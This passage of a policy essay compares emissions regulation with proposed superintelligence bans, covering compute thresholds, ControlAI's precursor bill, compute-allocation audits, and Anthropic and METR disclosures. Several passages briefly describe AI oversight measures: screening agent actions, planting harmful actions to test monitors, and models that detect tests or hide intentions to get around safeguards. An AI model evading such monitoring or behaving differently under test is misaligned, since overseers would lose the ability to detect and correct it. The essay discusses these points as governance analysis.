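According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, with less than 10^26 FLOP of computing power. He credited rapid progress in algorithms and argued that computing power was no longer enough to judge what a model can do.

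A government relying on a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of those models. The United States had such a rule until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that made companies report training runs above that size. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25, which would catch more of them, and the American superintelligence bill would start its pause at the same level. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then in about two years a developer could use just under 10^25 to match a model that takes 10^26 today. If it improves sixfold a year, that would take about sixteen months.

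backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking computing power. Such plans assume that anyone who can train a dangerous model needs a cluster big enough for inspectors to find. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but not necessarily the strongest. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in larger models, the agreements have more time.

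At the speed MIRI assumes, training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 13,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

| When training starts | H100s needed, threefold a year | H100s needed, sixfold a year |
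|---|---|---|
| Now | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| In one year | 4,300 | 2,200 |
| In three years | 480 | 60 |

So Kaplan's figure is worse for agreements that would start in a few years than for one that started now. He added that many of the 2026 Claude models used "considerably less", so most of them may have needed much less than 10^26. Each threefold reduction in computing power moves the dates in the table earlier by a year or less.

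### A filter or a legal limit?

Heim and Koessler defended a more modest use of compute thresholds, as a first filter to help regulators pick out models that deserve closer attention. A developer above the threshold would notify the government and test its model, and the safety measures it had to take would depend on the results. They thought regulators should generally not base these measures on computing power alone, because some large models are harmless and some small ones are dangerous. But they allowed for precautionary measures based on computing power, as long as regulators could remove them later if they proved unnecessary.

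Heim and Koessler also saw reasons to raise a threshold over time. Large models might turn out to be safer than feared, and cheaper training might bring many small companies under rules meant for rich ones. Those reasons matter less for a ban on superintelligence, because its supporters would accept stopping a hundred harmless models to prevent one catastrophe. MIRI's cap is the kind of precaution Heim and Koessler allowed for, but it could last for decades.

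Dean Ball, a policy writer who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has been a prominent critic of this approach. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because he thought lawmakers should regulate harmful conduct rather than a general-purpose technology. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models. The rules might apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year, such as $1 billion.

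They had two main reasons. Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning and from working longer on each problem, so the size of the original training run is a worse guide to a model's ability than it used to be. Much of the risk also depends on how a company behaves, such as how well it protects its models from theft and what it lets them do internally before release.

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) strengthens the first point by reporting that some recent models keep improving when given more computing power for a task than they ever had for a task in training. A model could therefore comply with a training cap and later become more capable because its owner used more computing power to run it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge early signs of this, but their draft does not limit how much computing power anyone may use to run a permitted model.

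Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that no other measure is available before training, since capability tests need a model to test. This is a good answer to people who would prefer a capability limit, but a weaker one to Ball, because a company's research budget is also known in advance. However, his proposal can only identify which companies to supervise, not which training runs to forbid. Like a compute threshold, it would also miss a small company that found a much cheaper method.

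A limit on all the computing power a company uses for research would combine the two ideas. MIRI's cap applies to single training runs, so a developer with a large monitored data centre could perform thousands of approved experiments below it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, favours restricting research computing as a whole, and uses a formula from Greenblatt to estimate its importance:

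software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplied a company's research labour by ten and its computing power stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). To restore the old pace, regulators would have to cut the company's research compute about seventeenfold. On this formula, computing power still strongly affects the pace of progress even when AI does the research, but regulators would have to know how much AI was contributing to know how much compute to cut. The size of that contribution is disputed. Tadepalli reports that METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, whereas he puts the share below half because the company would also have expanded its research computing.

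### The British precursors

ControlAI's bill relies less on computing power. It divides precursors into resources, skills and accelerants, and treats each differently.

| Precursor | What the bill names | What the bill does |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Computing power for AI | Makes designated suppliers record who gets how much, and report suspicions |
| Skill | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Makes developers take precautions against material improvements |
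| Accelerant | Automated AI research and development | Makes it a crime to pursue it intentionally |

The bill does not cap computing power. Its monitoring could show the home secretary that one company was using an unusual amount, but such use would not be an offence.

The skills matter most for proving a crime. A developer commits the reckless version of the main offence if there was a substantial risk that its work could lead to superintelligence and it went ahead when a reasonable developer would not have. It would be very hard to prove that risk for a technology nobody has built, so the bill presumes it once the work has produced a "material" improvement in a listed skill. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer acted unreasonably. Showing that it failed to take the required precautions, in a way connected with the risk, would be enough unless there was evidence to the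 contrary.

Under the intentional offence, work designed to materially improve a listed skill counts as work to facilitate superintelligence, whatever the motive. On that wording, a security firm that trained an AI to break into its clients' networks by itself and report the weaknesses could commit a crime that carries a life sentence.

Much therefore depends on the word "material". An improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would consider it "a meaningful increase" in the system's capacity for that skill. The home secretary can prescribe tests and thresholds, but the results would only be evidence, whereas an official sulphur dioxide reading is conclusive.

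If one model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks and its successor completes 46, the difference could easily be due to chance. If they completed 400 and 460 of 1,000 comparable tasks, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the improvement would almost certainly be real. Competent experts could still disagree in court about whether it was meaningful, because statistics can't settle that question.

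The bill also doesn't specify which earlier system to compare a new one with. A developer might release ten models, each three percentage points better than the last, and find an expert to testify that no single step was material, even though the total gain was 30 points. A fixed ceiling on each skill would prevent this, but then the home secretary would have to choose it.

### Are the precursors easier to measure?

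Hacking ability is much easier to test than superintelligence. Examiners can see whether an AI breaks into a practice network without being better hackers than it is. They can also test the AI safely while it is still weak, and an error would probably not be fatal. ControlAI's draft would let inspectors test a system without the company watching, so that the company could not train its next model to pass.

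The other skills are harder to test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test of whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare their success rates. This measures how much the model helps people, but the British definition concerns what a system can do "independently", with no person meaningfully in control. A model could be a very good assistant long before it could do the work independently. Testing manipulation realistically would mean letting an AI try to talk people into harming themselves, which no ethics committee would approve.

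Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations "are not on track for the role they are expected to play". Since then, the problem Tillman describes has made evaluations harder. If a model keeps improving as it gets more computing power, a test with a budget of $1,000 per task may miss an ability that appears at $100,000. Examiners who test for precursors therefore face a milder version of the problem they would face in testing for superintelligence.

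Automated research, the only accelerant the bill names, is hard to measure even for people with unusual access, as METR found at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, which would help. But the British offence also depends on who directs the work. It applies when AI carries out research "to a substantial extent" and determines or influences the aims or methods without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage.

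Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code in May 2026. Whether that would be a crime under the bill depends on what the engineers approved beforehand. A company might comply by having an employee click "approve" at each stage without reading much. Under the bill, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count for the skills, but the definition of automated research leaves out those words. A court might treat them as implied, or Parliament could add them.

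Both proposals involve the same trade-off. Chips and operations are easy to count, but each year they become a poorer measure of what a model can do. A model's ability to hack or automate research is more closely tied to the danger, but experts have to judge it. A regulator who capped compute would soon have to measure abilities too, because the only way to find out how far to lower the cap is to test what models trained just below it can do. MIRI's draft provides for such tests in the monitored band. Those models should be weak enough to test safely, unless someone has found another method as good as the transformer since the last adjustment.

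## Which parts of the emissions model can a superintelligence ban still use?

An emissions limit comes with procedures such as permits, audits and penalties, and a legislature can adopt some of them without the rest. The table shows whether a superintelligence ban can use each one.

| Component | What it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Permit before construction | Officials who can refuse before work starts | Usable |
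| Monitoring plan that officials approve in advance | Something countable, such as chips | Usable |
| Independent accuracy audits | A right of entry and an agreed procedure | Usable |
| Missing data counted against the operator | A known worst case | Usable for computing power, not for capability |
| Public reporting | Figures that do not help rivals | Usable, if inspectors see more than the public |
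| Numerical limit | A known relation between the number and the harm | Usable only as an early action level |
| Freedom to choose the method | Mistakes that people can correct | Usable only far from the forbidden line |
| Limit on the probability of catastrophe | A credible way to estimate it | Usable only as a goal |
| Averaging | Good days that make up for bad ones | Not usable |
| Trading | Harm that depends only on the total | Not usable |
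| Paying for excess | Harm that money can offset | Not usable |

### Permission before construction

The Clean Air Act forbids companies from building a large new source of pollution, or making a major change to an existing one, without a permit. Congress added this programme, New Source Review, in 1977. A new coal plant generally needs a permit if it could emit 100 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. Where the air meets national standards, the applicant has to use the best available pollution controls and show with computer models that the plant will not raise pollution above those standards.

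Whether a plant meets the threshold for New Source Review depends on what it could emit at full capacity, unless an enforceable limit keeps its emissions lower. This makes New Source Review closer than a smokestack limit to the superintelligence bans, which also govern what a system could do. Officials also decide on the permit before the plant is built, so if they refuse it, there is nothing to repair or destroy.

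MIRI's draft treaty uses this procedure for medium-sized training runs, but officials would have to decide without knowing what the finished model could do.

New Source Review exempts existing plants until their owners modify them, which gave owners a reason to keep old plants running. In 1999 the federal government began suing utilities for rebuilding coal plants without permits, and the utilities replied that the work was routine maintenance. An AI law that exempted existing models would similarly encourage developers to keep improving the old ones. MIRI's draft partly prevents this by capping further training, but it doesn't cover improvements to the software around a model.

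### Logging the work that chips do

Power plant operators must file a monitoring plan that describes their instruments and calculations. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes something similar for computing power. Its goal is to slow AI progress by moving computing power from research that makes AI more capable to safety research and serving customers.

Each company would log every job its chips run, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and data, and links to any AI agents or further jobs they started. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into categories. Anything that makes AI more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also made AI safer. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, estimate how much computing power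 was idle, and publish the share of computing power in each category, perhaps every two weeks.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. A company that is slowing down uses 20% for capabilities research and 51% for serving customers.

An outside auditor would check these figures. According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the auditor has to confirm that the computing power it can see goes where the company says, and that the company has no other computing power.

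Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities research. Projects that used more computing power would be more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing power used by all the projects classed this way had really gone to capabilities research, the chance that the sample would include at least one misclassified project is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If only a hundredth had, the chance is 26%. So the sample would probably expose a large misclassification but could easily miss a small one.

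Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They claim that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. That figure is an estimate, not a trial result, and they say they are not very confident in any one detail of the proposal.

How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is 6% of. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a 15% cap on capabilities research.

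| If the error is 6% of | A reported 15% could really be | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| The reported share | 15.9% | 6% |
| All the company's computing power | 21% | 40% |

Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, 40% more research computing makes progress about 16% faster (1.4^0.45). Regulators could tolerate that, as they do small errors in smokestack monitors. But Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI-driven progress by only a year. They think that is probably too little time to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

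A regulator could borrow EPA's rule on missing data by counting all unlogged computing power as capabilities research. If a company reported using 15% of its computing power for capabilities research but had no records for another 10%, its official figure would be 25%. This works because the number of chips limits how much computing power could be missing, just as the sulphur in coal limits how much sulphur dioxide a power plant could emit. A regulator cannot do the same for capability, because nobody knows the upper limit of what an untested model could do.

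### What Anthropic has published

In September 2026, Anthropic published three measures of its own: the share of its AI research that AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the first results. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, though it was not fully autonomous in any part of the work. In August, about 30,000 agents at a time were working on the main internal research platform. The company screened every action before an agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the company's research computing went to safety.

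The blocking rate implies more than 21,000 blocked actions in a month, but that includes only the actions the screening caught. To find out what it missed, an auditor would have to plant harmful actions and count how many got through, much as testers check a smokestack monitor against the reference method. The computing figure covers only one week, whereas a power plant has to report every hour.

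Computing power is the easiest of the three to check. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company has also had to describe its computing use to investors. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Dean and Larsen want compute disclosures to move into financial filings like this one as soon as possible, because companies can face liability for false statements there.

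### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is one of the closest things so far to an independent audit of an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team could not freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

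Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of METR's key evidence. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety. Dean and Larsen's auditors would have to verify something similar.

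Anthropic's defence of the redactions is reasonable. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster" (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Emissions law rarely faces this problem, because a rival learns little about building a better power plant from someone else's sulphur readings. The Clean Air Act does not let companies withhold emissions data from the public as a trade secret. An AI regulator would need to give inspectors the full figures, under a duty of secrecy, and give the public a summary. The inspectors should decide what the summary includes, because a company could leave out whatever embarrassed it.

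Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged its criticism of the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Power companies also hire their own testers, but the companies cannot refuse the audit, and the testers must follow EPA's procedure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that in October the company began giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. A law could usefully copy these rules, but for now the evaluators depend on the company's consent.

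### A number as an early warning

American employers may not expose workers to benzene, which causes leukaemia, at more than 1 part per million averaged over an eight-hour day. At half that concentration, which regulators call the action level, employers must monitor the air regularly and offer medical examinations.

A superintelligence ban could use numerical thresholds set low enough that mistakes are still harmless. For example, once AI led 10% of a company's research, the company might have to admit inspectors, and at 25% it might have to stop training larger models. Officials would choose these thresholds partly by guesswork, but if the first were too low, the result would be some unnecessary inspections.

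Frequent readings matter as much as the level. Anthropic's share rose from 1% to 26% in about five months. An official who checked every six months might not have learned that the share had passed 10% until it was above 20%. With a disclosure every two weeks, and the share rising at its average rate, the official would have known by the time it reached 12% or 13%.

Some measurements will be too uncertain to show whether a developer has crossed an action level. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup, for example, ranged from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the action level were 2, a regulator could adapt the missing-data rule and use the top of the range. The developer would then have a reason to improve its measurements, since a narrower range might bring it back under the action level.

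Lifland distinguishes such conditional slowdowns from unconditional ones, such as a fixed cap of 10% on computing power for AI research. A fixed cap leaves less room for argument about whether a danger sign has appeared, but it slows companies even when their systems are safe. The highest action level could trigger a full stop. The first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. Regulators could enforce the pause by, for instance, making companies spend all their computing power on running existing models.

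### How much freedom of method?

Emissions limits let operators choose how to meet them, and that freedom also suits developers of narrow systems for weather forecasting or medical imaging. A developer could use any design as long as the system had no dangerous general abilities, and a disappointing experiment would cost only the developer's money.

Near the ban's threshold, searching for better methods is itself dangerous, because one of them might produce a superintelligence. A regulator could therefore allow only approved methods there, as MIRI's draft does, and write work-practice rules like those for asbestos crews. This could block a safer method that nobody had approved yet, so the regulator could add an exception like the one in the Clean Air Act's work-practice clause. A developer could apply to use a new training method after showing, on small models, that it made them easier to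 control without making them much more capable.

### Limiting the probability of catastrophe

Nuclear regulators also can't wait for a serious accident to learn how to prevent one. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident. If other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, the reactor may add a risk of 1 in 2 million a year. The commission's staff also use a simpler target: each reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of serious damage to its core.

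Engineers estimate such probabilities by listing the ways an accident could start and multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 10,000. But if one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, both fail about one time in 1,700, which makes the accident six times as likely.

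Nuclear engineers have maintenance records for generators and pumps, and about 20,000 years of reactor operation worldwide to check their risk estimates against. Even so, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima badly damaged or destroyed five reactor cores, about one for every 4,000 years of operation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats its safety goals as guidance and regulates plants mainly through more specific requirements.

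*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed a similar limit for AI, a monthly risk ceiling. Such a ceiling has to be very low because monthly risks accumulate. A ceiling of 0.1% a month allows an 11% chance of catastrophe over ten years. Keeping the ten-year risk to 1% would require a monthly limit of about 1 in 12,000.

To enforce this, a regulator would need a fairly complete list of the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe, a failure rate for each safeguard, and evidence about which safeguards might fail together. None of this exists in reliable form. Safeguards may well fail together if a company uses copies of the same model to do the work and to monitor it. Unlike a generator, a capable AI system might also look for ways around the safeguards.

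Testing cannot easily fill the gap either. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 consecutive attempts without a failure. The tests also need to closely resemble real use, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in it.

Economists can still use assumed probabilities to compare policies. Gan assumes that full-speed development has either a 75% or a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, and calculates that moving computing power from customers to safety research would cut this to 51% or 14%, respectively. An inspector could not use either starting figure to decide whether a company had broken the law, but a government could adopt a probability as a goal and use it to judge how strict its measurable rules should be.

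### Averaging, trading and paying

Averaging over time cannot excuse a day on which a developer ran a superintelligence. Regulators could average the share of computing a developer devotes to capabilities research, because research progress builds up over time, but they would need a separate limit on single training runs. Under a 15% cap averaged over two weeks, a developer could use all its chips for capabilities research for about two days.

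Trading in allowances suits sulphur dioxide because the programme limits only the total. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a similar market for AI, to reduce the computing that companies use to run their models, and with it their energy use and emissions. Trading makes sense there because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever data centre causes it. But if a superintelligence ban let ten developers each use 10^24 FLOP for training and trade their allowances, one could buy all the others' and train a model with 10^25 FLOP, far above the cap in MIRI's draft, without increasing the total. The market would also reward developers for getting more from each operation, and such progress weakens a cap on computing power.

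A ban could still use automatic charges for late or incomplete disclosures, because a regulator can demand the missing figures and doesn't have to prove that the delay did harm. But an automatic charge for exceeding the limit would let a rich company pay to build superintelligence.

### Leashes instead of guardrails

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for a different model for AI, management-based rules, which leave each company to plan for its own risks. They think AI is too varied for guardrails, which are fixed barriers, to work. They regard a leash as the more flexible strategy, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025). California's SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish a safety framework, is partly a management-based rule.

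Coglianese and Crum's argument is strong for most AI. A hospital's diagnostic tool and a bank's chatbot have different risks, and the companies know them better than any agency does. But Coglianese and Crum also write that a leash protects others only while a person keeps a firm grip on it, and the bans are meant to prevent a system that nobody could control.

Management-based rules also depend on the company's judgement, which may itself be in doubt. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it called it plausible that the true factor was above 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). One of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe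 from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy appeared to have been crossed.

METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey whose questions were not detailed enough.

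This can happen without anyone lying. A company that would have to slow down at 2 has a reason to treat an uncertain figure of 1.97 as below 2, which is the kind of self-delusion that one participant in the 2002 workshop worried about. Anthropic lets outsiders see more than it has to, so a less open company might make larger errors that nobody would find.

Still, METR could find the discrepancy only because Anthropic had written down its analysis. A law could keep the duty to document such analysis and let an outside body decide whether the company had crossed a threshold. Management-based rules would then suit the systems that a ban permits, but they could not replace the ban.

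### Standards for lifting a ban

Performance standards might be most useful for deciding when to end a ban. A legislature could turn the FLI statement's demand for scientific consensus on safety into tests that developers must pass, and the ban would stay in place if the results were unclear. Drug companies bear a similar burden of proof. Since 1962, they have had to give American regulators substantial evidence that a new drug works before they can sell it.

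The tests would measure how well people can control AI, which is easier to test safely than superintelligence. For example, independent examiners could hide dangerous behaviours in weak models and ask the developer to find them. If the developer found all of 59 independent examples, the examiners could be 95% confident that it would find at least 95% of similar ones (0.95^59 is just under 5%). Other tests could check how quickly the developer can stop a job, or whether its monitors catch harmful actions that the examiners plant.

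Passing tests on weak models would show only that a developer was ready for slightly stronger ones, because a superintelligent system might hide its intentions in ways that no examiner had thought of. The government could therefore issue permits in stages, each allowing a limited increase in capability and requiring new tests before the next. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, has similar milestones. Under a ban, an outside body would set the milestones and judge whether the company had met them.

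Examiners would also have to count failed attempts. If an unsafe developer has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, it has a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 independent tries. Requiring developers to register every attempt in advance would stop them from submitting only the successful one.

The FLI statement also requires public support, which a test cannot provide. Scientists could report that a developer had met every standard, and voters might still reasonably refuse the remaining risk. A legislature would have to vote separately on whether to accept that risk, and because some failures would be irreversible, it should be able to halt the programme between any two stages.
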